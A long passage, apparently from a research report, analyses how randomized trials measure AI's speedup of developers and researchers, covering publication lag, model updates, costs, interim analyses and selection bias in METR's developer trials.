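The working period is harder to shorten. Hiring more novices does not make laboratory cultures grow faster. Programming tasks, however, can be divided among more people. The 246 tasks in METR's first trial took roughly 500 hours in total, so 100 developers could finish them in a day. But such a trial would measure how well people use a new model on their first day with it. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning. In the biology trial, 40% of participants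 never uploaded an image to the AI, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped it find the fault.

Shortening analysis and publication would reduce the lag most. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so analysis and publication took more than twice as long as the laboratory work. METR's developers were still starting tasks in May 2025, and its paper came out on July 10. Researchers who write their analysis code in advance can have a first estimate within days of the last task. They can then publish it as a preliminary result, as METR did in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note on a pilot in which everyone worked on the same research task. Research notes get less review than METR's full posts. Rushing makes errors more likely, though, and METR's first trial already needed a correction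 after publication.

### The lags of four trials

| Trial | AI tested | Release | Fieldwork | Publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first developer trial | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 (3.7 Sonnet) | First half of 2025 | July 10, 2025 | 136 days |
| Biology trial of Hong and colleagues | Models of mid-2025 | No single date | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months from the start of fieldwork |
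| METR's second developer trial | Tools of late 2025 | No single date | From August 2025 | February 2026 | About 6 months from the start of fieldwork |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Claude Fable 5, compared with Opus 4.6 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | Between June and November 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 174 days |

The release date for Fable 5 is the date of Anthropic's system card. In the two trials without a single release date, the lag was longer than the table gives for models already out when fieldwork began, and shorter for any that participants adopted midway. METR's first trial has the shortest lag, but only for the newest model it used. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2024.

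For AI R&D acceleration, these figures understate the lag, because AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them and an outside trial usually has to wait for the release. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data METR examined at Anthropic included test scores for three internal models better than any public model. If those models were already speeding up Anthropic's research, a trial of public models could not have detected it.

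METR's investigation at Anthropic was not randomized, but its lag was much shorter than that of any of the trials. METR published its estimate of the company's October pace in November.

### How far models move in the meantime

By the time METR published its pilot, Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between November 9 and November 18.

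The top-ranked model changes about as quickly. On September 7, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The lead therefore changed at least three times in twelve weeks or less, an average of at most about four weeks per leader. At that rate, it would change about six times during the pilot's 174-day lag.

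A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, so counting changes does not tell us how much a trial has missed. METR's time horizon gives a better idea. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or about 120 days, for METR's original series. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put it at 89 days since 2024. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the growth during a trial's lag is

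growth = 2^(lag / doubling time)

METR's first trial had a lag of 136 days. Over that time, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow 2.2x with a doubling time of 120 days, or 2.9x with one of 89 days. When the trial's finding of a slowdown made headlines in July 2025, the best models could probably handle tasks two to three times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. METR's measurements are consistent with this. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. The same formula gives growth of 2.7x to 3.9x for the pilot's lag of 174 days, and roughly 4x to 7x for the biology trial's lag of eight months.

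These figures are rough because the horizon estimates are noisy. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a larger ratio than the formula gives for any of the four lags. Fitting a trend through many models averages out some of this noise, but it can't reliably show whether progress sped up in the last few months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the problem has grown as models have improved in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

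Horizons may also grow faster than AI's usefulness in real research, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He points out that from June to October 2026, the length of real research task that AI at OpenAI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

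These four numbers give a rough doubling time if we assume that success falls along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises by only about 30%, in line with Naam's argument, though estimating it means extending the curve well beyond the data. With a five-month doubling time, a result from real research work goes out of date more slowly than METR's benchmark suggests, but the 50% horizon would still have grown 1.9x during the first trial's lag of four and a half months.

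METR's pilot shows more directly than horizons do how much uplift can change, since doubling the horizon does not make people twice as fast. People using Fable 5 reached a given result 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. All the lags in the table are longer than that gap. One pilot on one task is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows that uplift can change a great deal before a typical trial's results come out.

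A long lag weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If a trial finds that an old model greatly speeds up research, newer models probably do too, so the warning is still valid when the results are published. A finding of no speedup may be out of date by then. The biology trial is useful evidence that the models of mid-2025 helped novices little, but it can't rule out that the models of February 2026 would have helped them.

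### Fixing the model or letting it change

Researchers have to decide whether participants will use the same model version throughout a trial. Fixing the version makes it clear what the trial tested, but that version gets older as the trial goes on. If researchers allow updates, the result reflects more recent models, but it is harder to tell what caused the result.

Sometimes the provider decides which version of a model researchers can use. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 was preparing a cybersecurity study when the chosen model began to refuse many more requests. The provider had updated it, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. The practitioner said a team that failed to notice such an update during a three-month study would be treating unlike results as comparable.

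If everyone with AI gets an update on the same day during a trial, the comparison between people with and without AI remains fair, but the result averages over the versions they used. If some participants get the update weeks before others, the trial mixes the effect of having AI with the effect of having a newer version.

METR's design works fairly well when model updates reach all participants, because random assignment spreads the tasks with and without AI over the same months. The average result then roughly reflects the AI available halfway through the fieldwork. In an eight-week trial, allowing updates makes the result only about four weeks more current than fixing the version on the first day would, which is a small gain when analysis and publication can take five months. Distinguishing the versions' effects afterwards would require about four times the sample.

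The practitioners wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every change to a model and the system around it, and give researchers secure access to older versions. Providers already do some of this. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, so a trial could use it for a year. But the safety filters around the model could still change during that time. Anthropic says these filters block about 55% fewer legitimate requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, which suggests how much filtering can affect what users get done.

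It makes sense to allow model updates during a trial meant to warn of AI R&D acceleration, because the aim is to measure how much AI is speeding up research now, and researchers use the newest models. Keeping the model version fixed is better for finding out which of two models helps more.

Trials run at different times are hard to compare. One interviewee said that the same people tested six months later will be more familiar with AI and will perform differently for that reason. The comparison group changes too, because ordinary software now includes AI features. If the people without the tested model get faster, its measured uplift shrinks even if the model is as useful as before. Another interviewee noted that reviewers ask why a study did not use a different model, but rerunning a trial, unlike rerunning a benchmark, requires recruiting a new group of people.

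One practitioner's proposal to use staged rollouts as trials could reduce the lag considerably. Companies often introduce a product in stages because they cannot give it to everyone at once, which allows a comparison between people who have it and people who are still waiting. An AI company could do the same with a new internal model and choose by lottery which researchers get it first. The trial would start the day the model became available inside the company, include the people whose work matters, and require no recruitment. However, the comparison would last only as long as the wait, and colleagues who share code would pass some of the benefit to those still waiting. A company in a hurry may also be unwilling to withhold its best model from half its staff for more than a week or two.

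The interviews are limited evidence because only 16 of the 53 people whom Paskov and colleagues contacted took part, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. The paper itself lagged considerably, appearing in March 2026, about seven months after the interviews.

### A trial every six months

Righetti accepts that nobody can run a trial for every release. He proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each model, while researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often over time, to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. He also argues that the first trial makes later ones easier to interpret, because it measured what novices could do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

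The proposal depends on decisions being at least partly reversible. A company that releases a model without publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) can still tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds the model riskier than expected, but it can't do so once anyone can download the weights. Righetti says the proposal also fails if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far off.

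AI R&D acceleration is only partly reversible, because a company can stop its researchers from using a model but can't undo the research they have already done with it. If that research has produced a better model, the next trial may come too late to affect the most important step.

The longest possible wait for a warning is easy to calculate. Suppose that each trial tests the newest model, and that a model released one day later crosses the threshold. No trial will test a model above the threshold until the next round, and people will then have to wait for that trial's result:

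worst delay = interval between trials + lag

With trials every six months and a lag of 136 days, the longest delay between the crossing and a published result is about 319 days. If the crossing is equally likely on any day, the average delay is about 227 days (half the interval plus the lag). With the biology trial's lag of eight months, the longest delay is 14 months. In 319 days, horizons would grow by a factor of 6 if they doubled every 120 days, or 12 if they doubled every 89 days. METR's two developer trials left a gap of about a year. A speedup that first appeared with a model released in late February 2025, just after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not have shown up in a published result until February 2026.

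Even this calculation assumes that the trial detects the speedup at the first attempt. If its power is 50%, half of all real crossings go unnoticed for at least another six months. If the company waits for a second trial to confirm the first, the lag grows by the length of that trial.

One way to make up for the delay is to set the alarm below the threshold. Suppose the speedup factor grows by 50% a year and the threshold is 2x. Over 319 days, the factor would grow about 1.43-fold, so the alarm would have to go off at 1.4x to give warning in time. Halving the delay would raise that level to 1.67x, which would also allow a smaller trial. By the sample size formula given earlier, a trial needs just over 100 tasks to detect a true factor of 1.4x and about 45 to detect 1.67x.

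The company also needs time to respond. Righetti notes that the filters used to stop models from helping with biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. He wants companies to develop and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. In the calculation above, each month spent building safeguards after the warning has the same effect as an extra month of lag.

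### Whether rolling enrolment would shorten the wait

In a footnote, Righetti mentions a "continuous" trial, in which researchers would keep recruiting participants and observing how they perform as new models come out. The worst-case delay would then no longer include the interval between trials, only the time needed to collect enough data after a change and to analyze and publish it.

If such a trial completed about 50 tasks a month, roughly the rate of METR's first trial, it would take nearly five months to complete the approximately 242 tasks needed to detect a true speedup factor of 1.25x. If analysis and publication took another month, the warning would arrive after about six months instead of up to ten and a half. Detecting a factor of 2x takes only 25 tasks, so the warning could arrive after about six weeks. Rolling enrolment therefore helps most when acceleration is large and sudden.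 The trial would use around 600 tasks a year, compared with 492 for two separate trials of METR's original size.

The trial is much worse at distinguishing between models. If the leading model changes every four weeks, each model gets about 50 tasks, which is enough to reliably detect only speedups of 1.6x or more. To detect smaller speedups, the researchers have to combine several models, which means they are again measuring a changing mix.

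Checking results frequently also raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers check accumulating data five times and apply the usual 5% test each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect at least once when there is none. Medical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With five equally spaced checks, one standard method requires an estimate 2.41 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

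Interim checks can bring a warning of a dramatic change forward by months. If METR's first trial had been checked after a fifth of its tasks, or about a month of work, the standard error would have been 0.177 on the log scale, and the estimated speedup would have had to reach 1.53x to raise an alarm. This first check would have had a 93% chance of detecting a true speedup of 2x, a 45% chance for 1.5x and about a 13% chance for 1.25x.

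Publishing a trial's interim results can affect its participants. They know whether they have AI, and Paskov and colleagues warn that their expectations of it can influence how they work. A developer who reads mid-trial that AI makes people faster may rely on it more, or put less effort into the tasks without it. In medicine, a separate committee often sees the interim data and keeps it from everyone else. An AI company and its outside evaluators could use the same arrangement to act on an early warning before the full results are public.

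## What a trial costs

Money partly determines how many tasks a trial can include and how often researchers can repeat it. The cost consists of the participants' pay, the AI and computing they use, the staff who run the trial, and the work that the control group finishes late or not at all. Few groups publish a full budget, so most cost figures are estimates.

### Participants' pay

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings from METR's first trial, which was 29% of the developers' total hours. The developers therefore worked about 493 hours, which comes to about $74,000 at $150 an hour. Each developer also spent up to five hours on calls, interviews and listing tasks, which adds at most $12,000. METR paid three more developers but left their work out of the results, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. If those three worked as many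 hours each as the others, they cost another $14,000. This gives an upper estimate of about $100,000 for participants' pay.

METR cut developers' pay to $50 an hour for its second trial, which had more than 800 tasks. If these tasks also averaged two hours, the developers' pay came to about $80,000, close to the total for the first trial, which had less than a third as many tasks. At the old rate, it would have been about $240,000.

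At equal precision, the second trial saved about 40% rather than two thirds, because its tasks gave noisier results. With the first trial's developers and projects, METR could have reached the same standard error with about 455 tasks, at a cost of around $137,000. METR thinks the lower rate probably made some developers less willing to take part, and it may pay more in future for shorter, more intensive experiments.

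### More precision and longer tasks

Paying a developer $150 an hour for a two-hour task costs $300. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes about four times as many tasks. To detect a speedup of 1.12x instead of 1.25x, METR would have needed about 980 tasks instead of 246, and the developers' pay would have risen from $74,000 to about $295,000. Distinguishing a speedup of 1.97x from one of 2x would cost more than $10 million.

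Trials also cost more as models improve, because tasks have to get longer to stay informative. Once a model can do a two-hour task alone, a trial of such tasks mostly measures how long people take to write a request and check the answer. The speedup on these tasks may be enormous, but by then researchers will spend most of their time on other work. OpenAI similarly wrote in September 2026 that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

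In METR's first trial, the average task took about two hours, twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes. For a model with a horizon of eight hours, a task of the same relative length would take a person without AI 16 hours, or two working days. At $150 an hour, that task costs $2,400 in the control group. If AI doubles people's speed, it costs $1,200 in the AI group, so the control group accounts for two thirds of the pay. The imbalance can be much larger. One developer in the second trial told METR they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. At the same rate, such a task costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without it.

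The following table estimates participants' pay at $150 an hour for a trial with 80% power at the 5% level. Half of the tasks go to the control group, and task length is the time a task takes without AI. The estimates assume that longer tasks are no harder to predict than shorter ones.

| True speedup to detect | Tasks | Pay with two-hour tasks | Pay with 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 25 | $6,000 | $45,000 |
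| 1.5x | 73 | $18,000 | $150,000 |
| 1.25x | 242 | $65,000 | $520,000 |
| 1.1x | 1,300 | $370,000 | $3 million |

If AI doubles speed, a trial with 16-hour tasks is still a cheap way to confirm that it has an effect. Detecting an acceleration in its early stages, which is the purpose of a warning signal, costs up to 66 times as much.

Longer tasks also require more people. In the first trial, METR planned to fund around 40 hours of work per developer, enough for two or three 16-hour tasks. With that limit per developer, a trial able to detect a 1.25x speedup would need about 87 developers instead of 16. Results from the larger group would at least generalize better to other developers.

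If tasks have to lengthen in step with time horizons that double every four months, the cost of each task done by hand grows eightfold in a year. Researchers can limit this cost by stopping everyone after a fixed time and comparing how far they got. In its fixed-task pilot, METR gave each participant eight hours of active work. At the first trial's hourly rate, that would cost $1,200 per person, however long the full task would take.

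### AI usage and computing

In early 2025, AI usage added little to the cost of a trial. METR gave 13 developers Cursor Pro subscriptions, and they used the models only lightly. Agents that work on their own for hours cost far more. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day in mid-August, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. In November, it reported that the figures for October were $2,400 and $23,000.

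These are the list prices that outside customers pay, and running the agents probably costs OpenAI less. The company also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

At $150 an hour, a participant's eight-hour day costs $1,200, half the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's agents. The developers in METR's first trial worked about 62 such days in total. If METR repeated the trial with agent usage at OpenAI's median, and developers used AI on about half of those days, the agents would add about $74,000 and double the cost. At the 90th percentile, they would add about $700,000. Outside developers might use agents much less, especially on a fixed budget, but the trial would then be less representative of how people work inside the leading companies.

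Trials of AI research also need computing power for experiments. In July, METR (2026) reported on its tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, and people may run fewer experiments than agents do. But in a trial of such work, the control group would also need computing power for its experiments.

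### What a control group costs an AI company

Inside an AI company, the largest loss from a trial may be the work that the control group doesn't get done. A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough indication of its size. The company asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports 101 respondents.

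A control group instead keeps its colleagues and compute but loses its agents. If the median answer is right, taking agents away from a team of ten for three months costs the company about as much as taking away four people for the same period. That is one person-year of work, or $300,000 at $150 an hour. Researchers at leading AI companies probably cost their employers considerably more than that rate. METR's design would cost roughly half as much, since each person could still use AI on half of their tasks.

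The answers also imply a speedup. Suppose six people with agents do as much as ten without them, and a team's output is proportional to its headcount. Agents then multiply each person's output by 10/6, or 1.67x. The same reasoning applied to compute gives 1/0.7, or 1.43x. However, larger teams usually produce less per person, which lowers the first estimate. If output grew with the square root of headcount, that estimate would be 1.29x.

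These calculations rest on answers to a hypothetical question, which are weak evidence. The researchers did not have to give anything up, and those who offered 40% of their team's headcount presumably did not include their own jobs. Few of them are likely to have seen a team lose that many people, or to have recently worked without agents for three months.

People also seem to misjudge the value of AI to their own work. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but METR itself gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the survey estimates.

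A company can also estimate the time lost in a trial without a survey. Suppose it ran a trial of 246 tasks that each take 16 hours without AI, assigned half of them to the control group, and found that AI doubled speed. The control group would spend an extra eight hours on each of its 123 tasks, or 984 hours. That is about half a person-year, or about 0.1% of a year's work for a research staff of 500. The loss would matter more if the trial included people an urgent project depended on.

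### Whether staff or money is the main barrier

In his post for METR, Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talent, especially excellent operations staff, and that cost matters less than people might assume. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It also needed people to organize it. Future teams will have to work out how to teach novices to use new models and how to search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice from an AI.

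METR's first trial required similar work on a smaller scale. Most developers had an onboarding call, one to four check-ins and an exit interview, which together took 1.25 to 2.5 hours per developer. That is 20 to 40 hours for 16 developers, and would be 110 to 220 hours for 87. To label the recordings, METR also needed people who could program and had used Cursor, and it planned to check a tenth of their work.

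Staff may therefore have cost more than participants. If running and analyzing the first trial took the equivalent of two people for six months, their time was worth about $300,000 at $150 an hour, four times what the developers earned. The staff time is a guess, but even half of it would have cost twice the developers' pay.

Righetti has some incentive to stress talent, because his post also advertises jobs at Active Site, the group that ran the biology trial. But his account is plausible, since money alone doesn't quickly produce people who have run such a trial before.

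Righetti's claim that most costs are fixed is less likely to hold for trials of AI R&D. He writes that once participants are recruited, adding another model for them to use is straightforward. But splitting 153 people into three groups instead of two raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%, and restoring the original precision would take about 77 more people. His participants were also novices, whereas a trial of AI R&D needs skilled people who can earn high rates elsewhere. With 16-hour tasks, a trial able to detect a 1.25x speedup would cost about $520,000 in participants' pay, more than the roughly $300,000 for staff. Righetti also expects teams of experts to be harder to recruit than novices.

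### Who can afford a trial

The biology trial's budget was similar to what large benchmarks cost. According to METR's post, LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million, and VCT, a set of virology questions, cost an estimated $0.4 million. Testing another model on an existing benchmark costs little, while a new trial needs people to do the work again. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, and that a benchmark loses much of its value once it can no longer show that models are worse than experts. Benchmarks are therefore worse value over their useful lives than they first appear.

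Reliable prices for evaluations of frontier models are scarcer. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, so there is no fee to compare. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. Running METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun cost more than $10,000. Such evaluations are probably much cheaper than a trial because the model does most of the work, but they don't directly measure how much faster people become.

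Cost is an obstacle for university groups and small nonprofits. It seems to have constrained even METR, which cut hourly pay by two thirds in a trial with more than three times as many tasks. With 16-hour tasks, participant pay for a trial as sensitive as METR's first would exceed half a million dollars, excluding the cost of staff, agents and experiments. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run trials. Either could probably fund two trials of this size a year.

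The money is trivial for a leading AI company. The developers' pay in METR's first trial would cover about 31 days of agent usage by one median OpenAI researcher at list prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile of usage spends the equivalent of the biology trial's entire $1.9 million in 83 days. The main burden on a company is the use of its researchers' time, particularly on urgent projects, where a few weeks' delay may matter more than the wages.

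## Developers who will not work without AI

METR had trouble repeating its developer trial, and a bigger budget would have solved only part of the problem. The trial compared work done with AI to work done without it, so it required people willing to do both. By late 2025, some programmers would no longer work without AI, and others would do so only on tasks where they would not miss it much.

### METR's second trial

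METR started the trial in August 2025 to see how AI's effect on developers was changing. It collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories from 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits brought a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

Tasks were again assigned at random, but the tools had changed. Most participants in the first trial had used an assistant inside their code editor. During 2025, more open-source developers started using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a whole task with little supervision.

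The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval −38% to +9%), a 1.22x speedup, and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%), or 1.04x. The gap between the two estimates is only about one standard error, so it may well be due to chance. If the recruits did gain less, that would be surprising, because METR had partly blamed the slowdown in its first trial on large projects that the developers knew very well, which suggests that AI should help more on smaller and newer ones.

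In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that these data were an unreliable signal of how much AI currently helps developers. Their main reason was that many more developers than before were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR still thought AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but based this mainly on conversations with participants.

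METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It says the new data suggest that recent models materially speed up developers, but it also calls the method "now unreliable". Both intervals include a slowdown, so the numbers alone don't support the claim of a speedup. The 18% figure also spread online without its caveats. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts that presented it as a finding of an 18% productivity boost.

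### People and tasks missing from the trial

Developers could avoid working without AI by staying out of the trial. METR found it harder than before to recruit and retain developers, and a larger share of them said they would not want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore tends to lack the developers who expect the most from AI. If they are right about how much it helps them, the measured speedup underestimates the speedup for developers in general.

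Developers who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. This also makes the measured speedup too low if AI helps more with the withheld tasks than with the submitted ones.

Both choices happen before random assignment, so the two groups of tasks remain comparable. The estimate is fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but it can differ greatly from the effect on all of their work.

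Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI makes her 1.1 times as fast on seven of them and three times as fast on the other three. METR's regression averages effects on a log scale, which corresponds to a geometric mean, so the true factor for all ten tasks is

(1.1⁷ × 3³)^(1/10) ≈ 1.49x

If she withholds two of the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures (1.1⁷ × 3)^(1/8), or 1.25x. If she withholds all three, it measures 1.10x. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger AI, changing only the gain on those three tasks.

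| Gain on the three best tasks | True factor | Measured, two withheld | Measured, all three withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.21x | 1.14x | 1.10x |
| 3x | 1.49x | 1.25x | 1.10x |
| 10x | 2.13x | 1.45x | 1.10x |

The measured factor falls further below the true one as AI becomes more useful. The developer will probably also withhold more tasks as AI improves, because she loses more time by doing them by hand. If she submits every task when the best three gain 1.5x, but withholds those three when they gain 10x, the measured factor falls from 1.21x to 1.10x while the true one rises from 1.21x to 2.13x. A series of such trials would show AI's effect shrinking during a rapid acceleration.

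This kind of selection can also cap the measured speedup. If developers correctly identify and withhold every task on which AI would at least double their speed, no trial can measure a 2x speedup, the level that matters for Anthropic's threshold.

The size of the bias in this example depends on how one averages. It is smaller, but in the same direction, when speedup is measured in total hours. The ten tasks together then go 1.36 times as fast when the best three gain 3x, and 1.50 times as fast when they gain 10x, because tasks that AI has already made short can save little more time.

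### Unfinished tasks, lower pay and different work

Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned this way. Unlike withholding tasks, this happens after assignment and makes the two groups of tasks differ.

If three tasks take one, two and eight hours by hand and half as long with AI, the true speedup is 2x. But if developers give up on the eight-hour task whenever they have to do it by hand, the finished tasks average 1.5 hours without AI and 1.83 hours with it, so AI appears to slow developers down. Adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long each task will take helps only if they expected the eight-hour task to be long.

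Abandoning the hardest tasks therefore makes the measured speedup too low. The direction of the bias is less clear for the developer who finished nothing without AI. The analysis can compare that developer's AI tasks only with other people's work, so the result depends partly on whether the developer is faster or slower than the forecasts suggest.

Lower pay probably made all of this worse. The developer who avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it would have earned an extra $900 for the 18 additional hours, compared with $2,700 at the first trial's rate. Some people who refused $900 would have accepted $2,700. METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, but it did not vary the pay separately, so how much each factor contributed is unknown. The pay cut probably lowers the measured speedup and also makes the two trials harder to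 compare.

Developers also told METR that they attempted different types of task when they had agents, favoring work that suits AI. This can make the speedup look too large. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a testing tool in one hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. The time ratio is 10x, but she would never have built the tool without AI, and it may be worth only as much to her as two hours of her usual work. Epoch AI similarly notes that the engineers who work on Codex would build less or build something different without AI, so the estimated time to reproduce their output by hand is an upper bound on the time saved.

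METR's design limits this problem by fixing each task's description before random assignment, but developers can still have AI in mind when they write the list. This bias may have been small in the second trial because developers also withheld many of the tasks best suited to AI. Encouraging them to submit every task would reduce the bias from withholding but increase the bias from writing tasks with AI in mind.

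Some developers also reported differences between the two conditions in code quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The comparison of hours understates AI's benefit if developers used the time it saved to write more tests, and overstates it if they accepted worse code. METR does not say which was more common, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

### Counting hours when several agents run at once

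Some developers had difficulty reporting how long a task took because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. For example, a developer might give three tasks to three agents and finish all of them in 90 minutes, dividing her attention equally. If each task would have taken an hour by hand, she has done three hours' work in 90 minutes, a speedup of 2x.

If she records the time from the start of each task to its end, each takes 90 minutes and the speedup factor is 0.67x, a slowdown. If she records only the 30 minutes of attention each received, the factor is 2x. Counting waiting time makes the measured speedup too low, but people may also forget the minutes they lose switching between tasks, which makes it too high. The first error is probably larger for agents that run for a long time, since the waiting can far exceed the work.

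Computer records can be more accurate than memory. To estimate how much time coding agents saved its own staff, METR (2026) divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which a person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. Amy Deng, who did the analysis for METR, had 5,305 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code.

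This method avoids counting the same minutes several times, but it is crude. It counts a five-second message as ten minutes and ignores ten minutes spent reading code without typing. It also gives a total for the day, whereas a trial that randomizes tasks needs the time spent on each task. Tasks done without AI leave no transcript, so researchers would have to time the control group another way, which could itself create a difference between the groups.

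The timing problem may still be modest for typical users. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by jellyfishresearch, reports from Claude Code usage data that most users run one or two agents most of the time. METR also judged the timing problem less severe than the missing people and tasks. But a trial meant to warn of AI R&D acceleration should include people who run many agents, because their work may speed up first.

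### What repairs can recover

Higher pay is the most direct remedy for refusals, and a trial of ordinary chatbot users suggests that it can keep people from dropping out. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group received an $80 bonus if they complied, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Although the two-week group had to give up more, 86% of them completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group had more money at stake.

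Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 7,900 people they screened, 2,895 were willing. The payment kept people in the trial, but the trial excluded anyone who wanted more. Developers who depend on agents for their work would presumably cost more to recruit than people who use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150. If the better-paid group submitted more tasks and showed a larger speedup, selection would be the likely reason. The difference in speedup would be hard to detect in a small trial, but the number of tasks submitted would be informative by itself.

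Another option is to require less work without AI. If developers had to do only one task in ten without it, instead of half, some who refuse the present terms might accept. Such a trial needs about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, because the small group makes the comparison less precise. The extra tasks may be worthwhile to include developers who would otherwise stay away.

METR's rule of counting every task in the group it was assigned to is also useful when developers secretly use AI on tasks where it is forbidden. Suppose AI doubles speed wherever developers use it. Suppose also that they use it on 84% of the tasks where it is allowed, as in METR's labeled recordings from the first trial, and on 20% of the tasks where it is forbidden. Random assignment then changes AI use by 64 percentage points, and the trial measures a speedup of 2^0.64, or 1.56x.

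Researchers who know both groups' rates of AI use can divide the effect on the log scale by 0.64 and recover the 2x. This gives the effect only on tasks where random assignment determined whether the developer used AI, not on tasks where she would have used it regardless. Analysis by assignment also cannot account for tasks she never submitted, since they were never assigned to either group.

An abandoned task has no completion time, but a partial record still helps. If a developer gives up after three hours without AI, researchers know the task would have taken her more than three hours. They can use that fact with statistical methods for incomplete durations, as medical researchers do when a patient is still alive at the end of a study. These methods usually assume that people who give up would have progressed at about the same rate as similar people who kept going, which is doubtful if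 they gave up because they were stuck.

When such assumptions are too strong, researchers can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the missing data. Suppose developers finish every task with AI but only 90% of those without it, and the measured factor is 1.25x. One standard method assumes that anyone who would finish a task by hand would also finish it with AI. A tenth of the AI tasks then have no counterpart in the other group. The researchers don't know which ones, so they calculate the effect once without the fastest tenth of the AI tasks and once without the slowest tenth, which gives the two bounds.

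With the spread seen in METR's first trial, this gives bounds of 1.11x and 1.41x, before accounting for chance. If 30% of the tasks without AI are unfinished, the bounds widen to 0.92x and 1.70x, and the trial can't even show that AI helps. The bounds apply only to tasks that people would finish both with and without AI.

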